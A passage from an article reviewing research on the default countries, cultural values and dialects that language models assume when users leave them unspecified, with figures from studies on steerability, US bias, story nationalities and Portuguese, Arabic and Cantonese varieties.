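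They then restricted only the first two tokens of a text to usable ones. The average distance in meaning between texts rose from 0.25 with no filter to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off rule. Results varied widely around these averages, but the increase is consistent with the idea that texts diverge at an early choice. If a doctor's surname settles the nationality, for example, it may be enough to intervene only on the surname.

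Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity on the assumption that all valid answers should be equally likely. A model that exactly reproduced actual shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent would therefore score only 0.80 out of 1. Their results show that the model has alternatives available, but not that it has the right shares for them. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. The researchers leave open which stage of training causes the problem.

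### Can the model take the other side when asked?

The simplest way to get a story about a Nigerian doctor is to ask for one. This works only if the model is steerable, meaning that it reliably adopts a group or perspective when told to. A narrow default matters much less in a steerable model, at least for users who realise they need to specify what they want.

Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training created a default under SFT, DPO and RLHF alike, also tested whether it damages steerability. They used a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of a cultural value. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

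- acceptance of hierarchy or a preference for equal say
- individualism or collectivism
- avoidance or tolerance of uncertainty
- achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made twelve training runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. The training questions were all multiple choice. The test questions were new, and more than half were about work and family, two areas of life that the training left out.

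The tests measured the model's default, which is how often it gives the trained side's answer when the request names no side. They also measured steerability, the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side, and recognition, the share on which it can tell which answer expresses each side. A question counts towards either share only if the model gets it right for both sides. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, including those from a later round of retraining on recognition questions.

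| Llama 3.1 | Trained side by default | Recognises both sides | Follows both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After retraining on recognition | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The 50 per cent at the start is an average over runs trained towards opposite sides. Steerability fell quickly, to 27 per cent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. By the end, the model gave the trained side's answer to almost every question, even when told to take the other side. The results for work and family were almost the same as for the areas it had trained on.

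After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini gave the trained side's answer nearly all the time by default at every β tested. Steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a strong KL penalty (β = 2) but fell below 25 per cent with a weak one (β = 0.05). A model with an almost completely one-sided default can therefore still follow instructions to give the other side's answer.

In RLHF, the default grew as the penalty weakened, from 52 per cent at β = 0.2 to 69 per cent at β = 0.05 and 92 per cent at β = 0.001. Steerability declined during training at every β, and it declined faster when the penalty was weak.

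Disagreement among raters protected the minority view less than one might expect. Dierking and colleagues simulated this disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. The table shows how often the model then defaulted to the majority view.

| Training labels | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75 / 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 / 45 | 47% | 70% |

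Under the weakest penalty, a 75/25 split had practically the same effect as unanimity. Each training question had only one label, so the training data contained no disagreement between raters about the same question. The reward model learned a general preference for the majority's side and applied it to nearly all questions, including most of those whose label favored the minority's side.

With a 55/45 split, the reward models gave the answers similar scores, and Dierking and colleagues link the weaker default to these small gaps. At β = 0.001, however, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. Ranking mistakes may explain the weaker default better, since the reward models scored the majority's answer higher on only about two-thirds of the new questions, averaged over the six dimensions, which is close to the 70 per cent default.

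### Failing to recognise the other view, or declining to give it

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to argue for collectivism may fail to recognise the collectivist answer, or it may recognise it and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues separated these cases by comparing recognition and steering on the same questions. Most steering failures came with recognition failures. In a minority of cases, the model recognised both sides but didn't follow instructions to argue for each.

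They then retrained the one-sided Llama models on recognition alone, using questions about which answer matched which side. Steerability rose from about 1 per cent to 95 per cent, but the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90 per cent of questions. That figure was 92 per cent or more in ten of the twelve runs, though it dropped to 35 per cent in the run towards short-term orientation. Steerability can therefore return without much change to what the model does when nobody specifies a side.

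Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition and steering requests have similar wording, so training on one may carry over to the other. Retraining also raised recognition well above its starting point of 76 per cent, so the model must have learned something new as well as recovering what it had lost.

The recognition test may also overstate how much information the model has lost, because it uses the same kind of answer pair as the training questions. A model that has learned to pick the individualist answer from every such pair will match the individualist description correctly and the collectivist one wrongly on every question. It will then score zero, even if it has all the information it needs about both views.

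The Llama model's free-text answers suggest that it kept much of that information. A judge model rated these answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 is neutral. When told to take the side that SFT trained it against, the Llama model averaged 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 afterwards. Its free-text answers still leaned towards the requested side, although it almost never picked that side's answer in the multiple-choice test. The near-total loss in the table is therefore partly an effect of the multiple-choice format.

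The free-text results for RLHF also complicate the link with the strength of the penalty. Steerability fell during training at every β, but the runs with weaker penalties did not end up less steerable. The final score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001.

A second experiment used Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, Llama recognised both groups' answers on 13 per cent of the questions but followed instructions to take either side (steerability) on 46 per cent. So on at least 33 per cent of the questions, it could take both sides without passing the recognition test. After one-sided SFT, recognition rose to 33 per cent while steerability fell to 31 per cent. Retraining on recognition still raised steerability to 66 per cent, even though the two measures had moved in opposite directions during SFT.

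These experiments all deliberately trained a model towards only one side of one value, using a few hundred questions at a time. Companies train deployed models on many kinds of tasks and values at once, and usually want them to follow instructions. Each set-up also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much chance contributed. They establish that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how much steerability an ordinary assistant has lost.

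Dierking and colleagues cite *Spectrum Tuning* by Sorensen and colleagues, which reports that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. That comparison is closer to ordinary use, but unlike the controlled training, it can't isolate the cause.

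## Which country does a model assume when none is named?

Users can steer the model only by naming a country, and a Canadian who asks about income tax may not think to do so. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report that, during the 2026 tax season, accountants in Canada were correcting AI-generated advice that applied American rules.

Wang and Suresh deliberately leave the country out of their requests and record which country the answer fits, as do Mor-Lan and colleagues in a separate study.

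### Measuring a lean towards the United States

LocQA, a test set from Mor-Lan and colleagues, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the national currency, the shape of a stop sign or the emergency number. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the correct answers for 49 language-country pairs. Spanish is paired with 20 countries, English and French with seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese with one each. Each of 32 models answered every question once in each language, and a judge model recorded which of the listed answers each reply presented as correct.

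The first measure is US bias:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of replies that include the American answer. $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that would include it if the model answered each question for a randomly chosen country where the language is spoken. Suppose a language is spoken in four countries, and one always shares the American answer while the other three never do. Random choice would produce that answer 25 per cent of the time, so a model that gives it 60 per cent of the time has a bias of 0.35.

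The subtraction matters because many countries have the same answer to a question. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian is right for both countries.

In the 11 non-English languages, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of replies, compared with an expected 26 per cent. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Most of the replies that included the American answer did not simply substitute it for the local one.

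| Type | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: adds the American answer to the local one | Asked in Korean for the phone country code, lists Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection: prefers an answer that the US shares with some of the language's countries | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gives 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain | 8.7% |
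| Erasure: gives the American answer instead of a local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives the date of the American one | 6.5% |
| Framing: explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, adds a comparison with English | 1.4% |

The remaining 16 per cent or so contain the American answer only because it is also the correct local answer. Complete replacement is therefore fairly rare, at about one reply in 15.

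The bias depends heavily on the topic. For questions about the state and the country, 41 per cent of replies included the American answer, against an expected 10 per cent. For the three questions about law, 59 per cent did, against an expected 54 per cent, so there was hardly any bias.

A model can also show a low US bias by not answering. In 18 per cent of replies, the judge found none of the listed answers, and this share ranged from 5 to 51 per cent across models. Models that gave more usable answers had a higher US bias (correlation 0.80). The ranking of models stayed similar when Mor-Lan and colleagues left out replies without a listed answer, so differences in how often models answer don't fully explain the differences in bias.

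### Countries that share a language

The second measure, regional bias, compares countries within one language. For each country $c$ it divides the country's observed share of matching answers by its expected share:

$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

Suppose Germany, Austria and Switzerland have different answers to each of ten questions, and a model asked in German gives Germany's answer seven times, Austria's twice and Switzerland's once. Each country's score is its share of the answers divided by the expected share of a third, so Germany scores 2.1, Austria 0.6 and Switzerland 0.3. A score of 1 is neutral. Mor-Lan and colleagues average the distances from 1 to get one figure per model, which here is 0.73.

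In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In French, France was above 1 and Haiti, Congo and Mali were below. In English, the United States was above 1, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were below.

Scores rise slowly with the number of people who speak the language in a country. The logarithm of that number explains 41 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.41), while the raw number explains 14 per cent. According to the fitted line, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher.

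Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the models as "demographic probability engines", but the measured pattern is much flatter than it would be if a model answered in proportion to speakers or had collapsed to always answering for one country. A model that answered in proportion to speakers would favour the larger country ten to one. If a collapsed model always answered for Mexico when asked in Spanish, and all 20 countries had different answers, Mexico would score 20 and the rest 0.

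Population also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Larger countries tend to produce more online text, which may be the more direct cause, but the fit can't separate the effect of text volume from that of population.

### Tuned models list more countries

In LocQA, instruction-tuned models had a higher US bias than their base versions in every model family. But the tuned versions usually had less regional bias, meaning they treated countries with the same language more evenly. Both versions received the same three solved examples, such as 2+2, so that the base models would answer in the right format.

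Mor-Lan and colleagues explain both changes by the number of answers in a reply. A base model tends to name one country, while a tuned model tends to list several. Longer lists make both small countries and the United States more likely to appear. The increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (0.47) and not statistically significant, so the explanation is less certain for regional bias.

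Part of the 0.95 follows from how the measure works. In the language where one country in four shares the American answer, a model that answers for one random country gives that answer 25 per cent of the time, but a model that lists the answers for all four countries always includes it. The second model's US bias is 0.75, although it shows no preference for the United States. A complete list in Spanish also always includes the American answer, because the United States is one of the 20 countries.

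The Korean reply about phone codes is a better example of a real bias toward the United States, since a complete list for Korean needs only North and South Korea. But that reply also included Japan. LocQA tests only for local and American answers, so it doesn't show whether models add the United States more often than Japan or any other foreign country.

On these questions, tuned models name more countries than base models do and spread their answers more evenly among countries that share a language. This doesn't fit the idea that tuning only sharpens the base model's preferences, which should make tuned models name fewer countries and favour the leading ones more. The results resemble what Lake and colleagues found on disputed questions, where an assistant includes in one answer what a base model spreads over several.

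A model that names several countries in each reply may still collapse to the same list, such as Korea, the United States and Japan, every time it is asked. LocQA can't detect this because it has only one reply per question in each language.

Models sometimes give the American answer even when the request names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70 per cent right, the more accurate models tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (correlation 0.64).

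A better model can make fewer American errors in total even if they make up a larger share of its errors. If one model is wrong 30 per cent of the time and a fifth of its errors are American, 6 per cent of its replies contain such an error. If a better model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and half of its errors are American, the figure is 2.5 per cent. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports a similar error, the "default entity trap", in which a model chooses the globally dominant reading, such as American rather than British, even when the user clearly meant something else.

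### What happens when a model may give only one answer

Wang and Suresh tested what models do when they aren't allowed to answer with a list. They wrote 60 short prompts on legal and administrative topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a country. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese.

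The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message, was either empty, a request for a direct and concise answer, or a demand for a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country's rules each one mainly described. The table shows percentages of replies, pooled across the seven models.

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
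|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| Empty | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Single answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The study's main figures, American rules in 74.5 per cent of English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of Chinese replies, apply only when the system prompt requires a single answer. Without that requirement, nearly half of the English replies compared several countries and only a quarter settled on the United States. Asking for a direct and concise answer barely changed the American share, which was 25 per cent.

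In English, the demand for one answer mostly removed comparisons and general statements. Among English replies that settled on one country, the United States accounted for 83 per cent with an empty system prompt and 82 per cent under the demand. The average barely changed because the share fell from 96 to 76 per cent in the American-developed models and rose from 63 to 90 per cent in the Chinese-developed ones. In Chinese, comparisons also disappeared, but more replies became general, and the share describing China hardly moved.

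The language of the request explains the defaults much better than the developer's home country does. When required to give one answer, Chinese-developed models described American rules in 81 per cent of their English replies, compared with 70 per cent for American-developed models. When prompted in Chinese, American-developed models described China in 59 per cent of replies, compared with 46 per cent for Chinese-developed models.

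This need not conflict with LocQA, where American answers kept appearing in other languages, because the two studies count different things. A reply in Chinese that covers both China and the United States goes under "several countries" in this table, but LocQA would count its American answer. Language may therefore determine which country a reply is mainly about, while the United States still appears alongside it.

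Each model answered each prompt once per condition, at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to always taking the most probable token. The audit therefore shows each model's first choice for each topic. The 74.5 per cent also doesn't measure the chance that a user who repeats a question will get American rules, because the audit can't distinguish a model that slightly prefers the United States from one that never assumes any other country.

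The wording of the Chinese prompts may have pointed to China despite the precautions. The prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one prompt includes the name of an appeal procedure in mainland law. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from the effects of the translated wording or of hidden instructions that a provider may add.

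The prompts are also limited to bare noun phrases in two languages, while real users often give more context. A second person recoded 150 of the replies and agreed with the first coder on 83 per cent of them, which is high enough to support differences as large as those in the table.

Guessing the country from the language works for many users, but it fails for people who live in one country and write in the language of another, such as someone in Canada who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance. If they are new to the country's institutions, they may also be the least able to notice the mistake.

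### Values and manners without a country

Models also default to a country on questions about values, which no law or official number can settle. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave a survey based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions to eight models, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When no culture was specified, most of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. When a system prompt named a country, seven of the eight shifted their answers towards that country's, although they had trouble matching Japan and China.

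*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested what advice models give, which survey answers don't show, using 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the reference material, a host in Indonesia would put it aside to open later. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B gave advice with and without being told the country, and judge models compared the advice with the documented custom.

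When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the models' assumptions about the country.

Multiple-choice questions missed much of the problem, because a model can recognise a custom when given two options and still fail to recommend it in open-ended advice. When no country was given, the models picked the documented behaviour over its opposite 70 to 78 per cent of the time, but their open-ended advice matched it only 40 to 52 per cent of the time.

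Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just before the first word of the answer, with and without the country's name in the prompt. In all three models, adding "the United States" changed this activity less than adding any other country. The more a country's name changed the activity, the more it improved the advice (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). This suggests that the activity already reflects something close to an American setting before the model starts to write. Naming the United States still changed the activity somewhat, so leaving out the country is not the same as naming the United States.

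These models always took the most probable token, so the test shows only their leading answer, as in Wang and Suresh's audit.

Even when a request names a country, the model may not give a local view of it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, collected claims from 27 models on topics that included 12 countries. On the country-specific topics, the claims matched English-language Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

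### Real questions, and the software around the model

The questions in these tests were chosen because their answers depend on the country, which isn't true of most questions people ask. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used real English queries on subjects such as health, money and law to check whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no sign of a country. A judge model found this in about 9 per cent of answers without web search and 13 per cent with it.

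The lower figure is consistent with LocQA because the queries include ones like "Foods high in protein", which need no country. The statistical tests were designed to detect only an improvement from search, and showed one in Gemini but not in the other two models, so these figures don't establish that search makes matters worse.

When a model can search, the software around it can supply a country that the user never mentioned. In *Location, Location, Generation* (2026), Chen and Koudas asked two search-enabled models 300 questions that named no place, a third of them like "best plumber near me".

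When the software specified no location, GPT-5.4 mini asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63 per cent of the "near me" questions. When it searched instead, its sources overlapped more with those for American cities (0.25) than with those for cities in other countries (0.10). The country of the internet connection made no difference.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, ignored the coordinates that the software declared and followed the country of the connection. When asked which store has the cheapest groceries, it recommended No Frills in Canada, Tesco in Britain and Woolworths in Australia. Results for Gemini with search therefore depend partly on where the researchers' connection is. The connection's country is probably a good guess for a user at home, but it would mislead someone who is travelling or whose connection runs through another country.

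GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 are among the newest models in these studies. The results don't show whether models released in late 2026 have the same defaults.

### Nationality in stories

Defaults show more clearly in stories, where a model can't list every option. Professional writers who worked with language models for *Fabula* (2026) reported that characters were white and middle class, with Western names, when the writers deliberately left their background unspecified, though these reports are individual impressions rather than counts.

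In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample. They searched 500,000 very short stories by five older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for characters with a nationality other than American. But every prompt asked for an American, such as "an American doctor who works an overtime shift at the ICU". The stories therefore show whether a model gives an American character foreign roots and which nationality it gives other characters, but not which nationality it picks when the request leaves it open.

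Half of the prompts were neutral, meaning nobody had power over anybody else. Of the 250,000 stories these produced, only 210 had a character whose nationality or heritage was not just American. Another 11,620 mentioned a foreign country only in some other way, such as through its cuisine or language, or as a travel destination.

Nguyen and colleagues contrast the 210 stories with the 14.3 per cent of the US population born abroad. But there is little reason to mention where a cook's family comes from in a story of under 100 words, so a cook whose origins go unmentioned may still be an immigrant. The figures show that these models rarely mention foreign roots, but not how many immigrants the models leave out.

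The other half of the prompts paired a character in a stronger position with one in a weaker position, such as a doctor with a patient or a star student with a struggling one. Foreign nationalities appeared 8,919 times in the weaker role and 145 times in the stronger one, a ratio of more than 60 to 1. Much of this ratio arises because the prompts made the stronger character American. For example, "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need" allows the patient to be Nigerian, but the doctor could be Nigerian only by being Nigerian-American.

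No African country appeared in the stronger role, though African countries appeared often in the weaker one, where Mexico, France and India were the most common. Italy accounted for 42 per cent of the foreign references in the stronger role, nearly always because somebody was teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food.

Some nationalities were also limited to very few roles. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries whose characters had similar roles, out of 150 possible roles, and measured the entropy of each group. The entropy for characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine was equivalent to about 7 equally common roles, compared with about 19 for a group that included France, Japan and Brazil. In 59 per cent of cases, characters from the first four countries were the new employee whom an American software developer mentors. This is partly stereotyping, but it also resembles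 mode collapse, because most stories that include such a character give them the same role.

To test whether the word "American" caused the pattern, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 stories in which the stronger character came from one of 195 countries. Only 172 of the stories included a character of another nationality, always in the weaker role. Of those 172, 21 had an American lead, more than for any other country. The models' tendency to pair a strong local character with a weaker foreigner therefore seems strongest when the lead is American.

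The change of model may also have played a part. Nguyen and colleagues argue against this because the rate for American leads was similar in both experiments, at 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. But the 1.8 per cent figure includes the neutral stories, which have no weaker role. Without them the rate is 3.6 per cent, so the newer model's rate was less than half the older model's.

Even when a request names the nationality, the stories can differ mainly in scenery and have much the same plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Palestinian ones had olive trees, but in country after country, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event.

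## Which dialect does a model use when none is requested?

A model can list the tax rules of several countries in one answer, but it has to write that answer in some dialect. An English answer about an engine fault, for example, will probably mention either the hood or the bonnet.

Some studies record which variety a model uses by default. Others address the model in a variety such as Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and check whether it replies in that variety. Others test how well a model understands or judges a variety. Models often understand dialects that they hardly ever write, so a model's high score for understanding a dialect is weak evidence about which dialect it uses by default.

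### How American is the default English?

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten models for 50-word answers to two sets of questions, one encyclopaedic and one conversational. They first removed any question containing a word that differs between American and British English. They classified each answer by comparing how often its short word sequences appear in the American and British parts of Google Books. The table shows the percentage of encyclopaedic answers that were classified as American.

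| Model (developer's country) | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 79 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US) | 76 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 76 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 75 | 42 |
| Mistral Small 24B (France) | 74 | 48 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B (UK) | 74 | 70 |
| Falcon3 7B (UAE) | 74 | 66 |

Across both sets of questions, the models defaulted to American English in 66 to 79 per cent of answers. The developer's country made little difference. StableLM, from a British company, writes mostly American English even when asked not to. The three models whose answers barely changed after that request were also the three smallest, so they may be bad at following it.

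The models seem to write American English about as often as their training text does, which doesn't look like a collapse. The same method classifies 72 to 80 per cent of the material in six large training corpora as American. But the method labels every answer American or British, even if the answer contains nothing distinctive. It classified 93 per cent of news passages correctly, and it may do worse on answers of 50 words. It would therefore label some answers British even if a model wrote only American English. The figures for British English have the same weakness, and probably overstate how often the larger models ignored the request.

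### Replying to someone who writes differently

A user's spelling and grammar give the model a cue about which dialect to use, but early chatbots mostly ignored it. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Two reviewers counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety appeared in the messages and the replies. One feature of Kenyan English is leaving out articles, as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

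The replies kept 78 per cent of the features of standard American English and 72 per cent of the features of standard British English. They kept 16 per cent for Indian English, 13 per cent for Nigerian English, 10 per cent for Kenyan English, and between 2 and 4 per cent for each of Irish, Scottish, Jamaican, Singaporean and African American English.

The British figure overstates how much British English the model keeps. Eight of the nine British features the model kept are also normal in American English, and British spelling was about 40 percentage points less common in the replies than in the messages.

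Among the other eight varieties, retention was higher for those with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that larger populations produce more training text. But the correlation is based on very few surviving features: 12 for Indian English and one each for Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English.

Native speakers then rated replies to the other eight varieties as worse than replies to the two standard ones, by 19 per cent for stereotyping, 25 per cent for demeaning content, 15 per cent for condescension and 9 per cent for comprehension. Telling the model to imitate the user's style didn't solve this, so replying in standard English is not always the worse choice. With that instruction, GPT-3.5's replies contained more stereotyping and showed poorer comprehension. GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18 per cent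 worse for stereotyping.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested newer models with 287 requests, each written in standard American English and in six other varieties. Their convergence ratio compares how much the replies differ with how much the requests differ:

$$C = \frac{d(\text{replies to variety}) - d(\text{replies to standard})}{d(\text{requests in variety}) - d(\text{requests in standard})}$$

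Here $d$ is the density of the variety's features, usually the percentage of possible places where a feature actually occurs. Phrases that a reply copies from the request don't count. Suppose the density is 40 per cent in the Singlish requests, 4 per cent in the replies to them, and zero in both the standard requests and their replies. The ratio is then 0.1.

In five deployed chatbots, the ratio was at most 0.009 for African American English and between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, with ratios from 0.12 to 0.50. It has its own grammar and much of its own vocabulary, so the chatbots may treat it more like a separate language than like informal English.

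A model with a low ratio may still be able to write the variety. When asked for African American English, a tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters used the variety's features at 57 per cent of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1 per cent in the model's ordinary replies. However, Kou and colleagues used fixed rules to convert the requests into each variety, without matching how often real speakers use its features, so the ratios might be different for messages that people actually write.

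### Speakers, written text and prestige

American English has more native speakers and more online text than British English, and it also has high prestige, so we can't tell which of these factors leads models to default to it. The factors are easier to separate in other languages.

In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) held 74 short conversations in Portuguese with each of 20 models, using questions worded to suit both Brazil and Portugal. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

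| Model | No variety requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (specialised for Brazil) | 8.1 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio 8B (Llama fine-tuned for Portugal) | 12.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B (trained for Portugal from the start) | 91.2 | 95.9 |

Eighteen of the 20 models leaned towards Brazilian Portuguese. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal and dominates the Portuguese text in large datasets, so we would expect this lean from either the number of speakers or the amount of text. Neither explains the near-even scores of Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, since a model that matched the two populations would score about 5.

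An average near 50 could mean that half the answers are Brazilian and half European, or that individual answers mix the two. When linguists read the weaker models' replies to requests for European Portuguese, they found some that combined Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. Gemini 3 Flash judged all the answers, including its own, which casts some doubt on its own score, but it agreed with two linguists more closely than they agreed with each other.

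*ALBA* (2026), another test set for European Portuguese, notes that Brazilian influence is hard to avoid even when the user writes to the model in European Portuguese.

Arabic is a clearer case because the default, Modern Standard Arabic, has no native speakers. People grow up speaking Egyptian, Moroccan or another dialect and learn the standard later, mainly for formal use. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024) tested nine models with requests in the spoken Arabic of eight countries. Its score multiplies the probability that a reply is in dialect by the probability that it fits the right country. Nearly all the scores were below 50 per cent, mostly because the models replied in Modern Standard Arabic.

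One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. Yet native speakers judged that tuned models understood the requests well, and their Arabic was no less fluent in dialect. These models default to the Arabic of formal writing and schooling, regardless of how many people speak it.

For Cantonese, low prestige and a lack of text are hardly separate explanations, because low prestige can reduce how much people write in a dialect. Cantonese has about 85 million speakers, but formal writing in Hong Kong uses a standard based on Mandarin, and many people have long regarded written Cantonese as vulgar. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) reports finding 477,298 distinct Cantonese documents in thirteen years of web snapshots, compared with 2.5 million in standard written Chinese in just eight snapshots from 2025.

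Cheng and colleagues write that no open-weight model produces colloquial Cantonese. That may be slightly too strong, since in one of their own examples a Qwen3 model reasons about a maths question in Cantonese. Their modified version of Qwen3 drifted towards formal words shared with Mandarin, such as 現在 for "now" instead of the Cantonese 而家. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) also found that two older open models mixed Cantonese with similar languages.

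The models' understanding is less affected. In *HKCanto-Eval* (2025), the stronger models scored about 7 points lower on academic questions when these were in Cantonese, though errors in the machine translation may explain some of that drop.

The script of a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), Qwen 1.5 correctly identified a spiky yellow fruit as a pineapple when asked in the simplified characters of mainland China, but called it a papaya when asked in the traditional characters of Taiwan.

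For Spanish, the available tests measure how well models know each variety rather than which one they use by default. *It's the same but not the same* (2025) gave nine models a multiple-choice test on seven varieties, and all of them identified the Spanish of Spain best. Spain has about a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers, so the models' accuracy doesn't track the number of speakers.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) reports a larger test, covering 934 words. The link between a country's digital resources and the models' knowledge of its words depended on the question format. Neither result shows whether a model asked for a story in Spanish will call a car a *coche*, as in Spain, or a *carro*, as in much of Latin America.

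### What post-training adds

Comparing a base model with its tuned versions can show whether post-training creates a default dialect or strengthens an existing one. For English, post-training mostly seems to strengthen the existing default.

Kou and colleagues tracked ten lines of open models across training stages. In OLMo 2 7B, the convergence ratio for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after SFT and 0.06 after DPO, and didn't change after reinforcement learning. For African American English, the base model's ratio was only 0.02 even when it simply continued the user's text, so it could not fall much further in post-training. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones before post-training lowered the ratios.

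Nayeem and Rafiei measured the log loss per token on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used an American or British form. All ten models in this test, five base models and their tuned versions, had a higher loss on the British sentence, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. The gap was larger in each tuned version than in its base model.

Whether post-training pushes a model towards standard Arabic depends on the model. The base versions of Cohere's Command models kept to the user's dialect better than the tuned versions, but Llama 3.1 did about as well after tuning as before.

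An earlier paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found a similar inequality in how well models understand speakers from different countries. It used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. Nine versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word. The base models were right only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. In one line of Mistral models, SFT raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American players, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

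Across the models, the gap between varieties grew during SFT from about 1 point to as much as 17. Much of this inequality could have existed before tuning, because models that nearly always fail can't show a large gap. Preference training after SFT changed the gap much less.

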